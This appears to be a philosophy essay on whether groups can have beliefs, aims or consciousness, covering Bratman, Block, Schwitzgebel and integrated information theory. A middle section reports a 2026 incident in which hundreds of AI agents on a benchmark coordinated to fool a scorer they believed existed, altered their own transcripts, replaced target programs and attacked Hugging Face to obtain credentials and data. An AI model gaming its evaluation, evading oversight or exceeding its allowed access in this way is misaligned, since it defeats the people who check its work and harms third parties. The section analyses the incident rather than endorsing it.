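The staircase switches show that a group can carry joint information without having a goal. The news site raises the question of whether a group with a goal also has beliefs. The pair behaves as if it believes that the second headline will attract more readers, and the critic's prediction plays the role of that belief. But the prediction belongs to the critic, so, as with the false position on the ship, the state that most resembles a belief is in one component, even if the goal belongs to the whole.

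For a group to have a belief, the group as a whole would have to rely on some claim and be able to revise it. Suppose five AI agents repairing an online shop have recorded in a shared log that the payment server is at fault. One agent redirects customers to another server, one drafts a notice to them, and one orders a replacement part. The other two run tests. One of these two, judging by its own results alone, would put the chance that the payment server is at fault at only 30%, but it works from the log because the agents have a rule that an entry stands until two tests contradict it. When a second test contradicts the entry, the agents replace it, and all five change what they are doing.

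This group meets many of a functionalist's conditions for having beliefs, and its view can differ from a member's. Yet the log entry might add nothing to Riedl's measure of synergy, because all five agents read the same log, and whatever the entry reveals about their next steps could be predicted from each agent separately. Low synergy doesn't count against a group's having an attitude, nor is high synergy enough to establish that it has one. Jørgensen and colleagues' test comes closer, since it would show whether the five respond to changes as one agent would, but it identifies a group's goals rather than its beliefs.

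The agents in both experiments had no way to do anything like this. Riedl's agents received only two kinds of signal, and the agents in the naming game saw only letters and scores. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, could write to one another.

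## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so any aim the attack may have had was not OpenAI's.

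*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these copies may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which matters here because coordination is the main evidence that a group had an aim.

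### Five days on a shared board

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, yet the agents spent days trying to get around it. They called any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

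About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes. This successor then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of them on to others. Some worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, some on altering their own transcripts, and some on finding out how the scorer worked.

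The attack grew out of this research. On July 11, one agent posted a promising way to get data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to pursue it. By then, many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark.

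Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, when the attack was already winding down.

### Hundreds of agents with the same problem

Perhaps each agent only wanted to pass its own test. Drivers blocked by a fallen tree may all want it gone and may even lift it together, but the queue has no aim of its own, because each driver just wants to get home.

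The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack fit this quite well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels in detail.)

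The agents also didn't need an existing group to get the idea of cooperating. On July 6, OpenAI erased the messages on an earlier board. Two days later, new agents started two more boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as CyberScoop summarises it, traces the behaviour back to more than two months before the attack. This suggests the models were already inclined to look for one another when they got stuck.

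But many agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some volunteered to disable their own target programs to find out whether an easier version would load. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail. These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned or had little budget left. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Other agents set up experiments whose results would arrive only after the agents themselves had stopped running, and one called this altruistic. So at least some agents cared about more than their own scores. But individual agents could want others to pass without the group having an aim of its own.

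### Plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman describes something between similar individual aims and an aim of the group itself. Suppose Ana and her neighbour are going to paint the fence between their gardens. On Bratman's account, they share an intention to paint it if roughly the following is true:

- Each intends that *they* paint the fence, and not just that the fence gets painted.
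- Their plans interlock. Each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention, and in a way that fits the other's plans. If Ana insists on green and her neighbour insists on white, their plans don't yet fit.
- They are responsive to each other. If he is slow with the first coat, she waits before starting the second.
- All of this is out in the open between them.

Ana and her neighbour can have different reasons. She may like the colour, while he may want to sell his house. For Bratman, their shared intention consists of their attitudes and the relations between them, so it doesn't require a further mind.

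One small team on the board comes close to this. Its members had put an easier version of a target program in shared storage and agreed that only agent B would write there. The program disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated, unsure whether breaking the agreement was worse than leaving the program missing. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to let the others object, and uploaded its copy when nobody did. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing and monitor the target. D's plan took B's role into account, and each adjusted to what the other had done.

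Pressure from other agents doesn't necessarily rule out a shared intention. Bratman gives an example of something that does. Someone intends that the two of you go to New York together, but plans to get you there by throwing you into the boot of his car, which bypasses your intention. On the board, an agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". This pressure worked by persuading KAM1196A, which weighed the value to others against its remaining budget and apparently decided to go ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

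It is much harder to find one intention shared by all 700 attackers. Many picked a line of work without much deliberation, often with no clear idea how the attack would help. Some ignored requests to hold off. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Bratman developed his account for small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, but here a few agents on the board handed out much of the work. The attack seems more likely to have involved many overlapping shared intentions, each held by a handful of agents.

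### Could the aim outlast the agents?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as building an organisation in which a new "boss" took over from the founder. An organisation's aims normally survive changes of staff. If the board's aims survived this change, that would be evidence that they belonged to the group.

The founder's handover is weaker evidence than it seems. The successor had the same impossible task, so it would probably have tried to fool the scorer even without the founder's notes, which mainly saved it time. The successor's authority was also limited. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack.

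The research on the scorer is a better example. Several agents with little time left ran experiments on July 9, and then the work largely stopped. The successor revived it by appointing a series of agents to take charge, and they recruited new volunteers, who mostly failed. On July 11, one volunteer discovered part of the command that started the scorer. The project had continued while the agents working on it came and went. But it had nearly ended before the successor decided that it mattered, so its continuation may have depended on one agent's aim.

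The sudden loss of agents on July 12 was an unplanned test of whether the group could carry on without them. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of whom had stopped by early that day. A company that loses its managers usually appoints new ones, but the attack never recovered. This doesn't prove that the group had no aim, since many other participants had gone too and the agents had learned little about the scorer from the attack. On July 13, some of the remaining agents turned to another project under a new coordinator. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically. Agents that found the board later also adopted the signatures, which shows that the board's conventions could outlast the agents that invented them.

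Correcting dissenters would be another sign of a group aim. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first dropped the idea. The board's practice made the veto possible, but a single agent made the judgement. One agent also recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. To use its refusal as evidence about a group aim, we would need to know whether others tried to persuade it or gave its work to another agent.

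### Does one aim predict more than 700?

An interpretivist asks whether ascribing an aim to the group lets us predict and explain more than ascribing aims only to its members. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. If someone had predicted that the group wanted to understand the scorer and would therefore turn to Hugging Face as soon as it looked promising, they would have been right about at least 480 of these agents.

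This is impressive for a single ascription, but the equally simple claim that each agent wants to understand the scorer and reads the board makes the same prediction. Interpretivists often defend group attitudes on the grounds that a complete account of the members would be hopelessly long. That might be true of 533 dissimilar people, but here one sentence covers nearly every agent. The more alike the members are, the less we gain by treating the group as a single agent.

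The two predictions differ when an agent's own interests conflict with the group's. The agent that first proposed experiments on the scorer prepared a risky one for its own final submission, then removed it minutes before the end because it might have kept the agent from passing. That is easier to predict from the agent's own aim than from the group's. Recruiters looked for volunteers who were nearly out of budget, as a single planner would, though considerate individuals might do the same. But agents also overwrote one another's work and got angry about it, and a single planner has no reason to sabotage its own work.

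Ascribing an aim to the group works well for predicting where most of the effort will go, but less well for predicting what a particular agent will do. An interpretivist can accept this, since the same is true of companies. But the agents' individual aims also predict the shift of effort, so the attack gives her no strong reason to add a group aim. This may be a case where Dennett would say that both interpretations fit and no further fact determines which is correct.

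Experiments could provide better evidence, because the causal test of collective agency depends on what happens when conditions change. Researchers could tell half the agents that the scorer would accept their flags. If those agents cared only about their own scores, they would submit the flags and leave. Any that stayed might be serving a group aim or just being helpful, so researchers would also need to see whether they kept following the board's plan when they thought they could help more by doing something else. Nobody seems likely to run this experiment with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

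### Plans or just text?

A language model has learned from many stories about hackers, teams and heroic sacrifices, so it could write messages that sound like a conspiracy without having any aim. This explanation would be more plausible if the messages had little effect on what the agents did.

Some of the text may well be like this. An agent that found the board wrote "OH MY GOD!", which had little effect on what agents did. But the agents acted on their plans. D waited for its countdown to finish, the agent that received the veto sent no email, and hundreds of agents changed what they were working on because of one discovery. When a plan failed, agents proposed another. If agents write a plan, follow it for days and revise it when it doesn't work, a functionalist has good reason to say that they have an aim.

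More plausibly, the agents had aims but didn't always describe them accurately. The labels for the 100 agents depend on their written reasoning, which isn't a reliable record. An agent that wrote about helping its peers might have joined mainly because training had made it responsive to requests. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this. In July, shortly before their work began, METR called for investigations into which "motives" drive such incidents and how training produces them, according to The Decoder.

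We can check some of the stated motives against what the agents did. They could already generate their flags but kept working, so they must have wanted something else. This fits the finding that they wanted to fool the scorer, but they could also have been looking for real solutions, which would have satisfied the check they imagined too. The AI analysis put about 60% of the 100 agents mainly in the category of fooling the scorer and roughly 30% in a category that included looking for solutions and records of other runs, although the two were often hard to tell apart.

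The agents' similarity makes their cooperation harder to interpret. About 95% ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence that they have influenced one another. Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because a similar model had written them, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently on the same night. Agents that seemed to be responding to each other may therefore sometimes have been copies of one model reacting in the same way. But the agents had different tasks, budgets and histories. The successor didn't know what the founder had discovered until it read the notes, and D changed its plan because B had gone silent.

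The model probably had a standing tendency to look for cheats and help other agents, since separate copies kept doing both. But the aim of understanding this particular scorer arose only in copies working on ExploitGym, so it seems wrong to attribute that aim to the model itself. Similarly, identical twins may both want to become pianists because of their genes, but it would be odd to say that they have one ambition between them, or that their genes have it.

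### What the board kept active

The board could make the same content active in many agents at about the same time. On July 9, for example, agents were investigating why some of their working environments had crashed and reset. One volunteered to trigger a reset deliberately and promised to report what happened, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, others were posting that the damage was probably permanent, and then that nobody should repeat the test. The claim that this test permanently ends an agent's run now affected what many agents were willing to try.

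Being on the board wasn't enough to make a post active in Bartlett's sense. The first personal mailbox never received a message, and a warning that nobody reads is like Crane's money that could be withdrawn but never is. Wijk and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much a message changed what its reader did, then squared the ratings, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. By this measure, a small share of the messages had most of the influence. This is a rough measure of activity, and it relies on an AI model's judgement.

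The board also helped the agents revise their views. They first suspected that a shortage of memory caused the resets, but gave up this idea when several agents reported resets without a shortage. The strongest candidate for a group belief is the false claim that the scorer would check how agents had got their flags. The agents relied on this claim when they tried to replace programs, altered transcripts, warned newcomers and attacked Hugging Face. A functionalist could say that the group believed it, but the agents generally believed it too, and their own beliefs are enough to explain what happened.

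An instruction on the board could more easily stop matching what its author believed or intended. A reset wiped an agent's recent memory but left its posts in place, and one agent found messages there that it didn't remember sending. Another agent kept obeying a request to hold off, although many others were ignoring the request and the agent in charge had sent no update. The request still guided that agent's actions, whether or not its author still had it in mind. This is a modest example of an occurrent state that depends on the group, since it needed both the board and an agent willing to follow the request.

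Nobody has established that any of the agents, or the group as a whole, was conscious. Someone who thinks that aboutness comes from experience can still say that the messages were about scorers and resets because people had given those words their meanings. But the agents also developed names and terms of their own. Wijk and colleagues took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of some project, and only later learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the successor. The agents were already using it as a name, so the investigators' interpretation can't have made it one. A defender of the experience view could reply that the name has a distant human source, because it came from a program that people had named. Kriegel could say instead that an ideal interpreter would have understood the name correctly. That interpreter only has to be possible, so the messages could have been about something even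 if no conscious being had ever read them.

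## The United States and the nation-brain: whether the whole is conscious after all

So far we have assumed that a ship's team, a bank or a board full of AI agents feels nothing as a whole. If that is false, Overgaard and Salice's argument that FC Barcelona has no beliefs loses a premise, and a phenomenal intentionality theorist could allow that a company's thoughts have source intentionality. Explaining what rules out a conscious company is surprisingly difficult, even though most people find the idea absurd.

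### A nation that does the work of a brain

Ned Block argued against functionalism with a thought experiment known as *The China Brain*, in which functionalists persuade the Chinese government to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio that connects them to other citizens and to an artificial body. When the body stubs its toe, sensors in the foot set off some of the radios, the people holding them signal to others, and eventually the artificial mouth says "ouch". If pain is whatever plays the right causal role between injury and complaint, this system is in pain, but Block thinks it would feel nothing. According to *Functionalism and qualia*, this is why he accuses functionalism of "liberalism", or ascribing mental properties to things that lack them.

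Nobody could run the experiment. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* admits that China has too few people, and that they would be far too slow and would get bored and careless. But we can understand the case, so we can fairly ask functionalists whether the system would have mental states like ours.

Paul and Patricia Churchland object that Block badly underestimates how many people his system would need. In one of Block's designs, each person handles one row of a table, and each row gives the next step for one combination of internal state and input. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports the Churchlands' estimate that an adequate table would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. A human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and even if each could only be on or off, they would have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so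 our intuitions about it may be worthless. If each person stood in for one neuron instead, about 100 billion people would be enough. That is roughly twelve times the world's population, which is impractical but not hard to imagine.

David Chalmers has a more direct reply to Block, which Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues discuss in *Ep. 222* of their podcast. He asks what a creature halfway between a person and the nation-brain would experience. Suppose we replace Ana's neurons one at a time with citizens who send and receive the same signals, so that she behaves exactly as before. If the finished system feels nothing, either her experience vanished when we replaced one particular neuron, or it faded while she went on insisting that her toe hurt as much as ever. Both are hard to believe. This argument is a good reason to take the nation-brain's pain seriously, but it applies only to systems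 that copy a brain's organisation in detail, and no bank does that.

### Companies that intend and companies that feel

Block's example relies on our reluctance to say that a nation feels pain. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested whether people are equally reluctant to ascribe other mental states to groups. Participants were much more willing to say that a group has intentions without conscious feelings than to say that it has conscious states, as List (2015) reports in *What is it like to be a group agent?* A later study by Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian suggests that the intuition that groups feel nothing is to some extent culture-specific.

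The wording of such questions could matter a great deal. "The bank is upset about the ruling" may only mean that the bank is preparing an appeal. "The bank feels upset" makes us think of bodily reactions, such as a pounding heart, that a bank can't have. Someone might reject that sentence because a bank has no body, rather than because they think it has no conscious experience.

Ordinary speakers have some authority over what "believes" and "intends" mean, because the words get their meaning from how people use them. If people apply these words freely to things they think feel nothing, the ordinary concept of belief probably doesn't require experience. This supports Shevlin's view that belief is a shallow concept. Overgaard and Salice could answer that people also say a car doesn't want to start, without meaning it literally.

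How people talk about a company doesn't determine whether it feels anything. If it had experiences, it would still have them even if people found the idea odd. Huebner points out that it is just as hard to imagine a mass of neurons, skin and blood being conscious, and yet people are.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues about an existing country. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, and not because they have souls. He argues that, by materialists' own standards, the United States probably has a stream of experience over and above the experiences of its citizens:

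1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies in scattered parts, or have smaller animals as parts.
4. A scattered group could therefore be conscious, even if it were no cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States has the features that materialists think make brains special.
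6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. A "supersquid" has its brain spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light and can detach and swim away without interrupting its thoughts. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth, but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. It appreciates Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to refuse to call such creatures conscious because of the gaps between their parts.

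For the fifth step, he compares the flow of information in a country with that in a brain. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. The United States has about 300 million people, each with at least 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what these cells detect counts as information from other people, the total is again 100 trillion. The comparison is rough, since it counts the sight of things that people made long ago. He accepts that quantity isn't enough and that a conscious system must also use its information to pursue goals, and perhaps to monitor itself. The United States does this too. Its army steers round mountains, its census counts its own members, and its State Department announces its positions to other countries.

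Schwitzgebel replies to several philosophers who think that something is still missing:

- Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires fast, closely synchronised activity of a kind that neurons have. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine planet-sized aliens whose signals take hours to arrive. If they behaved like us, it would be hard to justify denying that they are conscious.
- Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, much as a thermometer's reading depends on its users. The reply is that citizens are parts of the country rather than outside users.
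- Daniel Dennett thinks that calling the country conscious is misleading, because it is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we can call it conscious without claiming to know what it feels like to enforce an embargo.

Other critics propose a rule that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated such a rule for pain, to exclude swarms of bees. Block replied that if tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each did the work of one neuron, the rule would imply that you stopped being conscious, although you would behave exactly as before. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a more sophisticated rule. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that this rule is ad hoc, may not exclude existing groups, and implausibly makes a group's consciousness depend on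 structural details inside its members.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the aliens to the United States. We accept that antheads are conscious because they act and talk like us, and even describe how it feels to leave their bodies. We accept that rabbits are conscious, though they can't describe anything, because their brains resemble ours. The United States doesn't have a brain like ours, and although it reports facts about itself, such as its unemployment rate, it doesn't describe any experiences. Antheads and rabbits show that neither a human-like brain nor human-like conversation is necessary for consciousness, but it doesn't follow that a system lacking both is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that both kinds of evidence matter only because they indicate sophisticated, well-organised processing, which the country has. Much of the disagreement among materialists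 is about whether they indicate anything more.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, doesn't insist that the United States is conscious. He says that readers could instead reject materialism, look for a good reason to accept materialism without that conclusion, or become sceptical of this style of metaphysics.

### How integrated is a company?

List finds such a reason in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory ties consciousness to phi (Φ), a measure of how much the parts of a physical system depend on one another.

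Suppose four people each hold up a red or a green card, and every second each of them shows the colour that one other person has just shown. They could sit in a ring, with everyone copying the person on their left, or they could form two pairs, with everyone copying their partner. To calculate Φ, we divide the four into two parts, A and B, and ask how much each part's next cards depend on the other part:

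Φ = EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

EI(B→A) is the uncertainty about A's next cards, in bits, if we know A's present cards but choose B's at random. We use the division that gives the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller part. In the ring, this means cutting the group into two neighbouring pairs. One person in each pair copies someone in the other, so the uncertainty is one bit in each direction and Φ is 2. In the other arrangement, we can separate the two pairs without creating any uncertainty, so Φ is 0. (This is the simplified definition that List takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't accept the theory.)

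Some evidence supports the link between integration and consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its neurons appear to be much less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex in a conscious person, but either local or widespread and stereotyped in an unconscious one. Critics reply that integration can't be sufficient for consciousness. Aaronson described a possible system that only does mechanical number-crunching yet has a very high Φ, a measure of integration. List needs only the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary for a high level of consciousness.

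List expects Φ to be low in companies, partly because their departments work like the two pairs of card-holders, with most of the interaction inside each department. Even on a board of directors, some members could start voting at random without much effect on the rest. If four of nine directors voted by coin toss, the other five would still read their papers and vote sensibly. List also argues that most of a company's information processing happens inside its members' heads. Chalmers suggested a similar objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it.

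The theory also has a rule that excludes group consciousness more directly. When one system is part of another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. The people in a company presumably have a much higher Φ than the company does, so the company isn't conscious. This would be true even of a very tightly integrated company, as long as its members' brains were more integrated.

This rule also has strange consequences. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many questions on the ballot that the electorate could become more integrated than any voter's brain. A single extra postal vote could push it past that point and make every voter unconscious, without changing how any of them behaves.

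But List's other reasons don't depend on the rule. He says Schwitzgebel shows only that the United States is integrated in an informal sense, which is compatible with a low Φ. He concludes that companies have at most a very small amount of consciousness, far less than a mouse has. This is an estimate, because calculating Φ exactly would require a complete map of how a company's parts affect one another.

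### The experience of a platoon

Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that some groups are much more integrated than List's examples. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Couples who have lived together for a long time often rely on each other to remember things, which makes much of their remembering depend on the connection between them. A platoon in battle constantly shares information about the enemy's position and its own supplies.

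These examples show that groups vary. But Kramer counts only information that matters to the group's task, whereas Φ covers everything the parts do. Each soldier's brain also controls his posture and stores his memories of home, and almost none of this depends on the rest of the platoon. So a platoon may have a higher Φ than an accounts department and still have a far lower Φ than a rabbit.

Kramer also rejects the rule that only one level can be conscious. He argues that a group can have a perspective that none of its members has. For example, if each member knows only their own age, only the group might be aware of the most common age. This is persuasive if someone collects the ages and the group uses the result. Otherwise, the members' information has not been combined, like that of the two programmers who each knew half of what was wrong.

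Kramer thinks that if a platoon were conscious, its experience would be unlike ours. It would probably come and go with the platoon's tasks, just as a company might be "asleep" outside working hours. The platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch. If one soldier heard a loud noise and another heard silence, the platoon would plausibly hear the noise, because its task depends on noticing such things.

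Sam Coleman argues that points of view can't combine like this. Suppose one person sees only red and another sees only blue. A single subject who saw both colours would have neither original experience, because each included nothing but its own colour. Kramer answers that an experience can change when it becomes part of the group's experience, yet stay the same for the individual. That may remove the contradiction, but we would still need a reason to think the combined experience exists.

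In *Consciousness Incorporated*, Pettit asks whether organising a group as an agent introduces a new, collective sort of consciousness. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2019) reads him as endorsing a mild version of this idea, meant to be interesting without being too "challenging and mysterious", but finds his exact commitments unclear. On one mild version, belonging to a group changes what its members experience, as when Carla feels ashamed on the bank's behalf. But this requires no conscious subject except Carla, so it wouldn't show that the bank can make the conscious judgements that Overgaard and Salice think belief requires.

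### Measuring who speaks after whom

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, estimated phi in real groups. Their versions of the measure use observed behaviour, because nobody has a complete set of rules for how people affect one another. In the simplest version:

phi = what the whole group's past reveals about its present − what each part's past reveals about that part's own present

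Suppose Ben usually speaks two seconds after Carla stops. Knowing when Carla stopped then helps us predict whether Ben is speaking now, and we lose this information if we look at each of them separately.

Their first study used 68 groups of four people, who worked on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face, and software recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second. The others used text chat. Groups with higher phi tended to do better across the tasks (r = 0.37, p = 0.003), so phi accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation fell to 0.29.

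They also studied the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. They treated everyone who edited an article in the weeks before its quality rating changed as a group, and groups that produced better articles generally had a higher phi. In a third study, they sampled one minute of internet traffic through a link in San Jose about every six months for six years. Phi rose over time in samples of 100 connected machines. It didn't rise when they chose the machines completely at random, but they hadn't expected to find many interactions that way.

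The measure is fairly crude. It records who spoke but not what they said, so a group could score well by taking turns talking nonsense. In the internet study, about two thirds of the calculations at first gave no value or an impossible one, and Engel and Malone had to remove the machines whose activity varied least. They present phi as a possible measure of collaboration and don't claim that any of the groups was conscious. Applying Tononi's rule would require comparing a group's phi with the phi of a member's brain. Engel and Malone compare groups only with other groups, so we can't tell from their results whether the group or the brain is more integrated.

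### Belief without experience

A functionalist may say that a bank believes a building is worth £200,000 because the bank's records, votes and plans play the right causal role. But many functionalists explain pain by its causal role too. A functionalist who accepts this standard for the bank's beliefs seems to need a reason for applying a stricter one to its experiences.

The problem is especially pressing for Baysan, who is a functionalist about attitudes but holds that there could not be anything it is like to be a group. Someone with his view could answer in two ways. The first is to limit functionalism to attitudes. List limits it this way because he sees no contradiction in a being that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing. On this view, a group's functional states don't automatically give it experiences. We would need a further principle to determine which functional states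 come with experience, and that principle might include groups. So this answer blocks the inference from belief to experience, but it doesn't show that groups feel nothing.

Global workspace theory, for example, could count some groups as conscious. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a central exchange distributes it to many specialised processes. List notes that a group could in principle have such an exchange. The message board that OpenAI's agents used worked a little like one when the warning about resets spread. But the workspace in the theory holds a limited amount of information for a short time, whereas the board kept tens of thousands of messages. Chalmers also objects that the theory doesn't explain why we experience the information in a workspace.

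The other answer is that experience has a causal role, but a much more demanding one than belief does. A bank can rely on a claim and revise it through minutes and meetings over several weeks, whereas pain might require the fast, dense interaction of a cortex. A bank could then have beliefs without pain. This fits actual companies well, but it doesn't support Baysan's stronger claim that no group *could* have experiences, because Block's nation might copy the more demanding role too.

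### When the members feel nothing either

Baysan also considers a variant of the nation in which every citizen is a zombie, with no conscious experience, but the radios carry the same signals as before. If functionalism about attitudes is true, the nation still believes whatever it believed when its citizens were conscious. If moderate phenomenal intentionality theory is true, the nation may have lost the experiences that made its states about anything. Without those experiences, its states would be about something only if people outside the nation or Kriegel's ideal interpreter could make them so.

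The variant also removes several popular reasons for denying that the nation as a whole is conscious. A rule against nesting conscious beings no longer applies, because the citizens aren't conscious. Dretske also can't object that the nation's representations depend on its citizens' conscious states. If these were the only obstacles, a bank would become a better candidate for consciousness once it had replaced all its staff with unfeeling AI agents. That is hard to believe, which suggests that having conscious members isn't the main reason banks lack consciousness.

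Integrated information theory avoids this result if Φ is low in the AI group too. List's point about departments would apply to AI agents that work mostly separately and exchange messages only occasionally. But his assumption that the members have a higher Φ than the group was plausible because the members had human brains, and it would need a new defence for AI agents. It also isn't obvious which levels to compare, because Φ belongs to physical systems and several agents can run on the same computer. The most integrated system might be a piece of hardware that corresponds to neither an agent nor the group.

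At most, the zombie nation shows that a group's beliefs don't depend on its members' feelings. It can't show by itself that a group of AI agents has beliefs, because its citizens do everything that people do, while existing AI agents may not play all the causal roles that belief requires. A functionalist about experience can't accept even the example, because she thinks a citizen who functions exactly like Ana also feels what Ana feels. To say that a group of AI agents had no conscious members, she would first have to examine how closely each agent's internal organisation matched that of a creature that feels.
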